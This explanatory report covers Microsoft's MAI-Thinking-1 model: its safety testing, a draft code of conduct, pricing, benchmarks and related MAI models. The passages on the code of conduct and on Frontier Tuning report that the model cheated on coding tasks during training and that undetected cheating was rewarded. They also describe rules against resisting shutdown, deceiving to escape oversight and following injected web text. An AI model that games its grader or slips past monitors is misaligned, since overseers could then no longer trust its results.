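Other developers have reported on some of these questions. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* covers strategic deception, sabotage, and how much the model could help with weapons and cyberattacks, including tests of versions with refusals suppressed. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), published the day after Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1, assesses chemical, biological and cyber risks.

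Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in February, sets the company's rules for testing models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft first checks a model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If these match those of the most advanced models, it tests for dangerous capabilities and rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. If the risk is high or critical, Microsoft must add further safeguards before release.

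The first check applies to any model that counts as a frontier model under laws such as the EU's AI Act, which presumes a systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. MAI-Thinking-1 may fall just below that threshold. Its pre-training and mid-training took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations by the earlier estimate, though reinforcement learning adds to the total and could raise it to the threshold. Microsoft promises in the framework to publish risk ratings, but the safety results it released with MAI-Thinking-1 don't include one.

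The model's middling performance makes the missing tests less worrying. Under the framework, Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to what people can already get. Anyone can download Kimi K2.6, which does better on Microsoft's benchmarks, so MAI-Thinking-1 probably adds little to the danger from coding or cyberattacks. This argument is weaker for biology, which those benchmarks hardly cover, and it doesn't apply to deception, since a less capable model can still mislead its user. For loss of control, Microsoft was still researching how to test models and what level of risk to accept.

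Microsoft published no new safety results with the public preview. On 12 August, the day the preview opened, it released a summary of the training data. According to the summary, Microsoft used an internal safety-tuned model to help train MAI-Thinking-1 to reason about safety, but the summary reports no tests. The Microsoft AI announcement kept its June passage on safety. In the catalogue, Microsoft lists reducing needless refusals among the areas in which training "additionally expanded". If this training took place after June, the model's balance between refusing and answering may have changed since the published tests.

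### The draft Code of Conduct

On 14 September 2026, a month after the public preview opened, Microsoft published a draft set of rules for how its models should behave. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

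*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks predictable safety and control above all-purpose superintelligence and unchecked autonomy, and requires AI to remain subordinate to people.

According to Gibson's summary, neither customers nor users can override certain prohibitions, including those against helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction and against deceiving people to escape oversight. A model must not resist when authorised people correct it, change it or shut it down. It must also keep its reasoning visible and stay within the task the operator set. If it delegates work to other AI systems, they must follow limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions too.

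Text from web pages or other outside sources must not change the core rules. This rule would address prompt injection, though writing it down doesn't make a model resistant to it.

Some provisions may conflict with Microsoft's promise not to refuse legitimate requests. Gibson describes the ban on cyberattacks as covering all exploit code, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw. Security teams write such code to test their own systems, so applying the ban literally would block some legitimate work.

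The rule about staying within the task may also require Microsoft to change how it trains its models. In the coding run, a model that stopped and admitted it couldn't solve the problem earned no more for the task than one that tried to cheat and failed, and successful cheating was rewarded if the monitors missed it. To teach a model to stop instead of cheating, Microsoft would need to reward admitting failure more than a failed attempt to cheat.

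Microsoft published the draft more than three months after announcing MAI-Thinking-1, and the draft doesn't describe that model. The six-week consultation ran until late October, and the company plans to revise the draft and use it to guide development from 2027. Some of its ideas, such as ranking instructions by who gave them, resemble how Microsoft trained the current model. But customers can't treat the draft as evidence that MAI-Thinking-1 accepts shutdown or stays within an operator's limits, and Microsoft hasn't published tests of either.

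## What it costs to use

MAI-Thinking-1 costs $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens on Foundry. When the public preview opened in August, this was slightly less than Anthropic charged for its mid-priced model, Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI has since cut its prices so much that a coding agent can cost less to run on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol than on MAI-Thinking-1.

Laurent (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Models Explained*, takes the input and output prices from Microsoft's Foundry blog. The third-party listing *MAI-Thinking-1 on Microsoft Foundry* showed the same two prices on 17 October and is the only source for a third, $0.20 per million tokens of cached input. That price is plausible because *Foundry Models定價*, the Taiwanese edition of Microsoft's price page, has a separate cached rate for the model, and because OpenAI also charges a tenth of the input price for cached input to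 its GPT-5.6 models. There is no sign that prices have changed since October, though what a customer actually pays also depends on its contract with Microsoft.

Microsoft AI's announcement of the model doesn't give a price. Four days after the preview opened, *Microsoft AI の変遷* (Kanemitsu, 2026), a slide deck based largely on the division's news posts, still listed the price as unpublished. The "$0.002" on Microsoft's product page belongs to a sample refund answer and isn't a price.

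Long prompts to MAI-Thinking-1 don't seem to carry a surcharge, since the price page has only one row for the model. By contrast, the GPT-5.6 prices that Microsoft published for Foundry apply only to "short context". Microsoft does say in its blog post that MAI-Thinking-1 pricing "starts at" the listed rates, which could mean that some requests cost more. At those rates, the most expensive single request, with 192,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, costs about $0.90.

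### What the three rates cover

Input is everything the customer's program sends, and output is everything the model writes. Output costs four times as much per token, probably because writing one token at a time uses the chips less efficiently than reading a prompt.

Cached input is text from a recent request whose keys and values the service has kept. This kind of caching normally covers only the start of a prompt, up to the first difference from the earlier request. If a program puts the current time at the top of its instructions, the service could therefore charge the full rate for everything below it.

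Microsoft almost certainly bills the chain of thought as output. OpenAI does this for its reasoning models, and Microsoft says in the catalogue that shortening the chains of thought reduced "the token cost of a typical response", which would make little sense if the chains of thought were free.

Customers probably can't read the reasoning they pay for. Citing Microsoft's documentation, Laurent reports that the service can return the reasoning in an encrypted form that developers aren't meant to inspect. This contradicts the product page's promise that customers can inspect it. To check the bill, customers have to rely on the token count in each reply.

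Laurent also reports that Microsoft offers only standard pay-as-you-go deployments for the model, not reserved capacity, so the catalogue's general passage about reserved capacity doesn't apply to MAI-Thinking-1 yet. The price page is consistent with this, as it lists a reserved price for only one MAI model, the older MAI-DS-R1. The third-party listing has no batch price either. A company therefore can't get a lower rate by committing to steady use or by letting work run overnight.

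### Two examples

Suppose an analyst sends a 20,000-token report, about 47 pages by Microsoft's measure, and asks a hard question about it. The model writes 15,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer.

- Input: 20,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.040
- Reasoning: 15,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.120
- Answer: 1,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.008

The total is about $0.17, and reasoning makes up 71 percent of it. If the model used 30,000 reasoning tokens, the question would cost $0.29. Asking for a shorter answer would save less than a cent.

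A coding agent's costs are quite different because its program resends the conversation with every call. Suppose the agent makes 40 calls, each with 2,000 tokens of new input and 1,500 tokens of output. Each call also rereads the earlier conversation from the cache, averaging 60,000 tokens per call as the conversation grows.

| | Tokens in 40 calls | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
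| Reread input | 2,400,000 | $0.48 | $4.80 |
| New input | 80,000 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Output | 60,000 | $0.48 | $0.48 |
| Total | 2,540,000 | $1.12 | $5.44 |

Caching cuts the bill by almost four fifths, but the service won't always find the text in its cache. The data scientist Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts the success rate at 90 to 100 percent, depending on the provider. At 90 percent, this job would cost $1.55.

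Woolf also writes that cache reads are 96 to 99 percent of coding agents' spending on tokens, and that a 75 percent cut in the cached price therefore lowers the total cost by 70 to 75 percent. This seems to confuse the share of tokens with the share of cost. In the example, cache reads are 94 percent of the tokens but 43 percent of the cost, so the same cut would lower the bill by about a third.

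### Prices of other models

The table applies the same two examples to models on sale in mid-August. The GPT-5.6 figures are Microsoft's Foundry prices, and those for Sonnet 5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash are from Woolf. TensorFeed's *MAI-Code-1-Flash* attributes the price of Microsoft's small coding model to GitHub.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Question | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
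| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $0.58 | $3.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 | $0.23 | $1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $1.24 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $8.00 | $0.17 | $1.12 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 | $0.09 | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.01 | $0.03 |

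Three of the models have an input price of $2, and MAI-Thinking-1 is the cheapest of them only because its output price is lower. It costs 16 percent less than Sonnet 5 for the question and 10 percent less for the agent, where cached input matters more. Writing text to the cache with OpenAI's models also costs 25 percent more than the normal input rate. The table omits this charge, which would add at least 4 cents to Terra's agent bill.

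The small models cost far less. DeepSeek V4 Flash would run the agent for about a thirtieth of the price, if it could do the job with the same number of tokens. On 11 August, the day before the public preview opened, Microsoft replaced MAI-Code-1-Flash with a version at a quarter of the price. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) attributes the cut to more efficient training and serving. If the cut applies equally to all three rates, running the agent on the new version would cost about $0.13.

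MAI-Thinking-1's price then stayed the same while its rivals' fell. From 1 September, a promotion lasting at least three months cut GPT-5.6 Sol's price on Foundry to $4 for input and $20 for output. On 29 September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 for input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. At those rates, the question costs $0.20, slightly more than with MAI-Thinking-1, but the agent costs less, at $1.00. Woolf, who has used GPT-6.1 Sol, rates it as comparable to OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-6 Astra.

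GPT-6.1 Terra followed a month later at half of Sol's rates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026). With Terra, the question would cost $0.10 and the agent job $0.50, less than half of what they cost with MAI-Thinking-1. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that developers in China had cut prices by as much as 99 percent over six months.

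### Why the price per token can mislead

These comparisons assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. A model with a higher price per token can cost less to use if its reasoning is shorter. In the first example, Sonnet 5 would cost the same as MAI-Thinking-1 if it used 12,800 tokens for its reasoning and answer instead of 16,000.

Microsoft hasn't published token counts for MAI-Thinking-1, but Kanemitsu reproduces the company's figures for its small coding models and two rivals. On SWE-Bench Verified, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash averaged 8,600 tokens per task and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 20,900. At the same price per token, Haiku would have cost 2.4 times as much, although the two models solved similar shares of the tasks.

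The success rate also matters, because a customer pays for failed attempts too. If every attempt costs about the same, then

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / share of tasks solved.

The same calculation works for tokens. These are Microsoft's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Model | Tasks solved | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per solved task |
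|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 62.9% | 17,000 | 27,000 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 51.7% | 14,200 | 27,500 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.7% | 21,900 | 36,100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.4% | 25,500 | 51,600 |

Microsoft AI advertises version 1.1 as using 25 percent fewer tokens per task in GitHub Copilot. On this benchmark it used 20 percent more tokens than its predecessor, but it solved so many more tasks that tokens per solved task hardly changed.

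Token counts also depend on the test conditions. Haiku 4.5 used 27,300 tokens per task in Microsoft's June comparison on SWE-Bench Verified, almost a third more than in the August comparison. A single published token count for MAI-Thinking-1 would therefore be useful, but customers couldn't use it to determine what their own tasks will cost.

### "Best price-to-performance ratio in its weight class"

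Microsoft makes this claim at the top of the model's catalogue entry. Further down, it claims the best ratio for reasoning and coding tasks without mentioning a weight class. The only support in the entry is that the model adjusts its effort to the prompt and that Microsoft shortened its chains of thought. Both are reasons to expect the model to cost less than it otherwise would, but neither shows how it compares with other models.

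Microsoft AI's announcement calls the reasoning cost-efficient without giving a cost. The Foundry blog, as quoted by Laurent, says the model competes with others in its weight class on SWE-Bench Pro at substantially lower cost. This is reasonable if the comparison is with GPT-5.4, which Laurent lists at about $2.50 for input and $15 for output on Azure. With equal token use, the question in the first example would cost $0.29 on GPT-5.4 and 42 percent less on MAI-Thinking-1. But GPT-5.4 was already outdated in June, and it may not be in the same weight class, since its size isn't public.

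Microsoft doesn't define the term. If the term refers to the number of active parameters, the obvious rival is the similarly sized Kimi K2.6. Kimi scores 58.6 on SWE-Bench Pro and MAI-Thinking-1 scores 52.8, so Kimi could cost 11 percent more per attempt and still match MAI-Thinking-1's cost per solved task. Microsoft would have to show that Kimi costs more than that, and it hasn't published a comparison.

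Microsoft's own range of models counts against the broader version of the claim. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash solves 72.6 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, within a percentage point of MAI-Thinking-1, at roughly a ninth of the price in the agent example. Microsoft tested the two models in different software, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but for ordinary bug-fixing that is unlikely to outweigh such a large difference in price.

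Microsoft publishes cost comparisons for its newer models. On 17 November, Microsoft AI announced that MAI Code 2 reaches 98 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40 percent of the price. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026) gives the conditions: an average over four benchmarks, run in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, with the cost calculated at a 50 percent promotional discount. If the discount applies only to Microsoft's model, the full price would be about 80 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's. That would make the claim much less impressive, though readers can at least check the reasoning. On the same day, Microsoft promoted OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as costing less per task because it uses fewer output tokens.

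A fair test would run MAI-Thinking-1 and named rival models on the same tasks with the same tools, using undiscounted prices from the same day. It would include every token, including those used for reasoning and failed attempts, and repeat the runs because costs and success rates vary. Reasoning settings also matter, because a rival model at its highest setting may cost several times as much for a small gain in accuracy.

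A company can do this on its own work without waiting for Microsoft. Running each model on fifty past bugs, at around $1.12 per bug, would cost about $56. The company should also record how long its developers spend checking the results, because an hour of a developer's time spent on a wrong fix costs far more than the tokens.

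## Its place among Microsoft's own models

MAI-Thinking-1 is Microsoft's general-purpose reasoning model, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have named any product that runs on it. The in-house text models in the company's products are usually coding models or versions of them. One likely reason is that MAI-Code-1-Flash, a much smaller coding model announced on the same day, scores about as well as MAI-Thinking-1 on most of the tests for which Microsoft has published both models' scores.

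### From a modified DeepSeek model to MAI-Thinking-1

The first reasoning model with the MAI name was MAI-DS-R1, the modified DeepSeek model, which systems-analysis.ru counts as part of the family.

MAI-1-preview followed in August 2025. Microsoft pre-trained this one itself, on about 15,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to *mai 1*, a page of technical notes. Like MAI-Thinking-1, it was a mixture-of-experts model, but it was not a reasoning model. MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore not the first text model that Microsoft AI trained itself.

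Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 newer GB200 chips, little more than half as many chips as before. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a GB200 at 2.5 times that, so the GB200s were almost 40 percent faster in total. The total computation also depends on how long each run lasted, so the difference in speed doesn't show how much more training MAI-Base-1 had.

MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-1-preview may have little in common beyond their general type. Microsoft switched to GB200 chips with the second generation of its design, so MAI-1-preview probably belongs to the first generation, which came long before Microsoft adopted 512 small experts and compression.

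### The family by job

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft AI announced MAI-Thinking-1 together with a coding model, two image models, two voice models and a transcription model. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) described one of the voice models as "coming soon". By late November, Microsoft had newer models for all of these tasks except reasoning. It released seven models on 17 November (Europa Press, *Microsoft presenta su nueva familia de modelos MAI*, 2026), and its website listed October versions of the voice and transcription models (Microsoft AI, 2026).

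| Job | Announced on 2 June | Newest version by late November | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Thinking-1 | Public preview on Foundry since 12 August |
| Coding | MAI-Code-1-Flash | MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash (17 November) | Generally available in GitHub Copilot; Flash also in limited preview on Foundry |
| Cybersecurity | None (the first came in the summer) | MAI Cyber 2 Flash (17 November) | Only in Microsoft's security products, from mid-December |
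| Images | MAI-Image-2.5 and a Flash version | MAI Image 2.7 and a Flash version (17 November) | Version 2.5 in PowerPoint and on Foundry since June |
| Voice | MAI-Voice-2 and a Flash version | MAI-Voice-2.1 (by mid-October); MAI Realtime 1, for live conversation (17 November) | Realtime 1 has a price per minute of audio |
| Transcription | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | MAI-Transcribe-2 (by mid-October) | Microsoft planned in July to use its own transcription in Teams |
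| Quick decisions | None | Microsoft-Decision-1.1 (17 November) | Generally available on Foundry |

Suleyman told Reuters in November that building specialised models for different fields helps Microsoft catch up with its rivals while lowering costs, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软发布自研编程AI模型MAI Code 2，正面挑战OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026). This approach suits Microsoft's products. Excel, for example, sends a model huge numbers of similar requests, so a small model that handles them well can replace an expensive general one. A general reasoning model, however, has to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on almost everything.

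The decision model is an exception to Microsoft's approach of training its own models. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*, reports that Microsoft built it on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The decision model makes small choices inside other software, such as which department should receive a complaint, and gives a confidence score so that the program can pass doubtful cases to a person or a larger model.

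This doesn't break Suleyman's June promise to train Microsoft's reasoning models from scratch. But Google chose the data for Gemma's pre-training, so a customer who picks Microsoft's models based on where their training data came from needs to check each model separately.

### What MAI-Thinking-1 adds to a much smaller model

MAI-Code-1-Flash has 137 billion parameters and uses 5 billion for each token. MAI-Thinking-1 is about seven times as large by both measures. At one byte per parameter, MAI-Code-1-Flash fits on a single Maia 200 chip, while MAI-Thinking-1 needs five.

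These are the tests for which Microsoft has published scores for both, with the small model's scores taken from Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026):

| Benchmark | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Code-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | 51.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 46.0 | 54.8 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 94.5 | 92.5 |
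| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 69 | 75 |
| AdvancedIF (complex instructions) | 85 | 71 |

The small model is ahead of MAI-Thinking-1 on three of the seven benchmarks. MAI-Thinking-1's lead on SWE-Bench Pro is about 12 tasks out of 731, well within the margin of error, and its lead on AIME is less than one problem.

The coding scores probably overstate the small model's ability relative to MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft trained and tested the small model with GitHub Copilot's software, which gives it information about the project and tools for checking its work, but tested MAI-Thinking-1 with a much simpler program. This difference can't explain why the two models' scores are so close in mathematics and science, however.

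Extra training is probably part of the explanation. Microsoft trained the small model on about 2 million synthetic agent tasks, starting with simple ones, and then used reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments. Microsoft didn't train MAI-Thinking-1 in environments designed for terminal work, which would help explain the small model's lead on Terminal-Bench.

The small model may also have learned from the large one. Its model card lists MAI-Thinking-1 as a dependency and gives "MAI-Thinking-1's mid-training checkpoint" as the starting point. Microsoft can't simply have continued training the same network, because that network has 962 billion parameters. It may have shrunk the network or started from a smaller model trained on the same data. It could also have used MAI-Thinking-1 to write or grade some of the synthetic tasks. If it did, the large model's main value to Microsoft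 so far may be in training smaller ones.

MAI-Thinking-1's main advantages over the small model are outside coding. Its 14-point lead on AdvancedIF suggests that it is better at following complicated instructions, including over several turns. Microsoft trained it on text in many languages, while the small model's card lists only English as a supported language. Microsoft also trained and tested it for general conversation, medical questions and long documents, for which the small model's card has no results.

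The large model probably knows more as well, since adding experts improved general knowledge the most in Microsoft's design experiments. But the near tie on GPQA is evidence against a large difference in science. Very hard problems would be a better test. MAI-Code-1-Flash solves only 6.3 percent of the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of research-style mathematics problems, and 40 percent of AMO-Bench, which uses Olympiad-level problems. Microsoft's main results for MAI-Thinking-1 don't include either benchmark.

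MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the cheaper version from August, scores within a point of MAI-Thinking-1 on SWE-Bench Verified, which makes the comparison even less favourable to the large model. Microsoft reports a 15 percent improvement over the first version on .NET, its programming platform. Unlike MAI-Thinking-1, version 1.1 can also read images (GitHub, 2026).

In October, Microsoft AI released a version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash that customers can download and run on their own computers, which they can't do with MAI-Thinking-1. The downloadable version stores each parameter in 3 bits instead of the usual 8 or 16. If the model still has 137 billion parameters, they take up about 51 GB. Microsoft recommends more than 120 GB of memory, which would leave room for the KV cache and other programs.

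### The models in GitHub Copilot

Microsoft put its coding models, rather than MAI-Thinking-1, into GitHub Copilot. GitHub (2026) began offering MAI-Code-1-Flash to individual subscribers on 2 June, starting in the code editor VS Code. Companies got general access on 26 June, according to GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise* (2026), but an administrator has to turn the model on. Copilot can also select the model automatically, so some developers may have used it without choosing it.

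By July, millions of developers had used the model, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026). They accepted its code about 10 percent more often than code from GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. Its users were also 6 percent more likely to return on several days than users of GPT-5.4 mini and 11 percent more likely than users of Haiku.

These figures come from real work, so they are a useful addition to benchmarks. But Microsoft doesn't say whether it assigned the models at random. If Copilot sent easier tasks to MAI-Code-1-Flash, or if developers picked it for simple edits, its acceptance rate would have been higher even if its code was no better. All three models are small, so the figures don't show how MAI-Code-1-Flash compares with the large models that developers can choose in Copilot.

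### How Frontier Tuning works

Frontier Tuning lets customers train a MAI model further on their own work. This changes the model's parameters, whereas a company that describes its procedures in a prompt has to include them with every request. In his June announcement, Suleyman says the most valuable training data is a record of how an organisation actually completes a task, including the steps and decisions involved.

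Suppose an insurer wants a model to check claims for storm damage. The process might work like this:

1. The insurer collects past claims, the documents its staff consulted and the decisions they made.
2. It sets up a reinforcement learning environment, a private copy of its claims software in which the model can look up policies and propose payments without paying anyone.
3. It creates a grader that compares the model's proposal with the staff's decision and checks whether the model consulted the right documents.
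4. The model attempts each claim many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.
5. The insurer tests the tuned model on claims that it kept out of the training data.

Suleyman promises that only the customer can use the environment and that the customer controls the resulting model. He doesn't say whether a customer could take the model to another cloud. Dotson reports that in November Microsoft also began letting Foundry customers use reinforcement learning to train supported models on their own data, with computing power Microsoft provides.

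The grader is probably the hardest part to get right. If the insurer's staff used to underpay certain claims, a model rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to underpay them too. A grader that checks only the amount will also reward a right answer reached for the wrong reason. Microsoft caught MAI-Thinking-1 cheating on coding tasks during training, and most customers have less experience with this problem than Microsoft.

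Tuning also has a fixed cost, so it suits work that a company does very often. If preparing and training the model costs F, and the cost per task falls from c₀ to c₁, the project pays for itself after

F / (c₀ − c₁) tasks.

In an invented example where the project costs $200,000 and cuts the cost of each task from $1.00 to $0.10, the insurer needs about 222,000 claims to break even. The calculation shows why Excel was a good place for Microsoft to start.

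### What tuning has achieved so far

Excel is the best-documented case. In June, Suleyman wrote that a MAI model tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 while being up to ten times as efficient. In July, Microsoft AI reported that the model used in Excel was on a par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks, based on user feedback. Microsoft made it by training MAI-Code-1-Flash further in an Excel environment. It also runs on older NVIDIA chips, the A100 and H100.

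The results are promising, but neither claim is very precise. Microsoft doesn't define efficiency, which could refer to money, tokens or computing time. "The most common tasks" also leaves out the rare and difficult ones, where a small model is most likely to perform worse. Microsoft can handle these by sending harder requests to a larger model.

The other June case concerns a "market-leading organization" that Suleyman doesn't name. A MAI model tuned to the organisation's standards had the highest win rate of any model tested, at about a tenth of the cost. He doesn't give the win rate or name the rival models or the base model.

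This case also can't show that MAI models are a better starting point than others unless the rivals had the same tuning. A company could tune an open model such as Kimi K2.6 on the same tasks and might gain just as much.

Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash*, its page for the November coding models, gives two newer examples. A mobile network operator writes that its version of Code 2 Flash outperforms GPT-6.1 Sol at standard 5G network analysis and is 50 times cheaper. A developer of automated-driving software tuned the same model on its past corrections for MISRA, a set of coding rules for the car industry. The tuned model's fixes were ready to use in 44 percent of the cases where the frontier models' fixes had needed human rework, and it cost less than a tenth as much.

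The 44 percent figure covers only cases in which the other models had fallen short. It doesn't measure how often Code 2 Flash would fail where they had succeeded, so the company can't use it to determine which model is better overall. It does suggest that using Code 2 Flash alongside the other models would save some human work.

The partnership with Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, is more ambitious and further from producing results. Microsoft and Mayo are building a medical model that draws on Mayo's expertise and patient records with identifying details removed. Mayo will own the model and use it first, and Microsoft will offer it to others on Foundry once it has been validated. In the Build keynote, Suleyman presented the partnership as the highest level of customisation. Neither the keynote nor the June announcement gives performance figures for the model.

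Microsoft hasn't named the base model for the Mayo project either. MAI-Thinking-1 would be a natural choice because it is the division's general model, but it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both medical benchmarks in Microsoft's own tests. If Microsoft used it, much of the improvement would have to come from Mayo's data and doctors. None of the cases published so far is known to use MAI-Thinking-1 as its base.

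### Which products use which models

Microsoft's products use MAI models mainly for specific jobs:

- GitHub Copilot offers the coding models.
- Excel uses its tuned version of MAI-Code-1-Flash for some requests.
- PowerPoint uses an image model.
- Dynamics 365 uses a voice model.
- Microsoft 365 and Fabric IQ, a service that organises company data for AI agents, use MAI Work Flash, which Microsoft derived from Code 2 Flash, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026).

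OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handle most of the remaining work in Office. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Copilot tasks from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook once all went to OpenAI, but software now sends each one to OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft AI. In July, Microsoft AI was still working on models for Copilot Chat, Outlook and PowerPoint, so those products probably depended mostly on its partners. Microsoft may have used MAI-Thinking-1 for some requests without announcing it.

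Microsoft's leaders have had different priorities here. In June, Suleyman said that Microsoft pays Anthropic a lot of money and that he aims to reduce and eventually end this spending, according to IT之家's *微软自研AI模型MAI开始接手Office应用 逐步替代OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026). But Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, persuaded Nadella to start paying for Anthropic's models in 2025, when customers were complaining about Copilot's quality. Parekh quotes him as calling the idea "heresy" at the time. Lamanna has good reason to use MAI models where they are cheaper and just as good, but he is unlikely to accept a worse Copilot to help Suleyman's division.

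### The November models

MAI Code 2 is the most important of the November models for anyone considering MAI-Thinking-1 for programming. Microsoft advertises it as reaching 96 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's performance at 5 percent of the cost. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, gives Microsoft's scores on the four benchmarks behind the performance figure:

| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
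|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6 | 78.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1 | 57.5 |
| Average | 63.2 | 65.3 |

The results behind the average are very uneven. MAI Code 2 beats Opus on two of the tests but solves only three quarters as many tasks on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov associates with complex work across a whole software project. That is awkward for Microsoft, because Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) lists reasoning about an entire project ("repo-wide reasoning") among the model's strengths. The cost figure is based on a promotional price that ends in May 2027, after which the cost would be about 10 percent of Opus's.

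Microsoft trained its first coding model with GitHub Copilot's software. If it trained Code 2 the same way, running these tests in Copilot suited Code 2. In a separate blind test, 258 raters preferred Code 2's user interfaces to GPT-6.1 Sol's in 64 percent of cases.

MAI Code 2 is almost certainly much better than MAI-Thinking-1 at command-line work. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 46.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while MAI Code 2 scored 84.6 on version 2.1. The test software also differs, but the newer version doesn't seem much easier, since MAI-Code-1-Flash scored 54.8 on Microsoft's earlier test and 51.7 on version 2.1. MAI Code 2 also has a lower list price.

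MAI-Thinking-1 still has two advantages over Code 2. TrustList notes that Microsoft hasn't yet tuned Code 2 for fundamental scientific research or very long agent tasks. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on millions of science and mathematics problems. MAI-Thinking-1 is also available to every Foundry customer, while Code 2 is available in GitHub Copilot. Microsoft has promised to release Code 2 on other platforms but hasn't given dates.

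MAI Cyber 2 Flash finds and helps fix security flaws. Microsoft claims that it beats GPT-6 Astra on CyberGym-E2E, a test of finding real vulnerabilities, at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) gives the scores as 92.3 and 91.5 percent. That is a difference of six or seven tasks out of 813, too small to show which model is better, and Astra appears to have used only half its reasoning budget.

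Microsoft handled one part of that test well. It excluded 92 tasks because they overlapped with its training data.

The other new models don't compete with MAI-Thinking-1. Europa Press reports that MAI Image 2.7 ranks first for editing images and fourth for creating them from text in Artificial Analysis' comparisons. MAI Realtime 1 is Microsoft's first model for live spoken conversation. Microsoft had already released a new transcription model in the autumn, and Microsoft AI's *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (2026) claims first place for the streaming model.

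### MAI-Base-2 and a possible successor

In October 2026, Microsoft AI announced MAI-Base-2, a pre-trained model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 80 billion of them for each token. It is almost three times as large as MAI-Base-1 and takes about 2.3 times as much computation per token. At one byte per parameter, storing the parameters alone would take 13 Maia 200 chips.

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on images as well as text. A reasoning model based on it could therefore read charts, screenshots and scanned pages directly, which MAI-Thinking-1 can't do.

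MAI-Base-2 can't replace MAI-Thinking-1 until Microsoft has trained it to reason. Microsoft could use self-distillation to transfer much of what MAI-Thinking-1 learned, so it wouldn't have to start that training from scratch.

A successor would probably also face stricter safety checks. If Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 30 trillion tokens, as it did MAI-Base-1, the usual estimate is

6 × 80 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

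That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, so Microsoft's framework would require at least the first stage of its risk assessment.

A month after announcing MAI-Base-2, Microsoft AI still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its reasoning model. However, companies that start using it now can expect Microsoft to replace it with a larger model.
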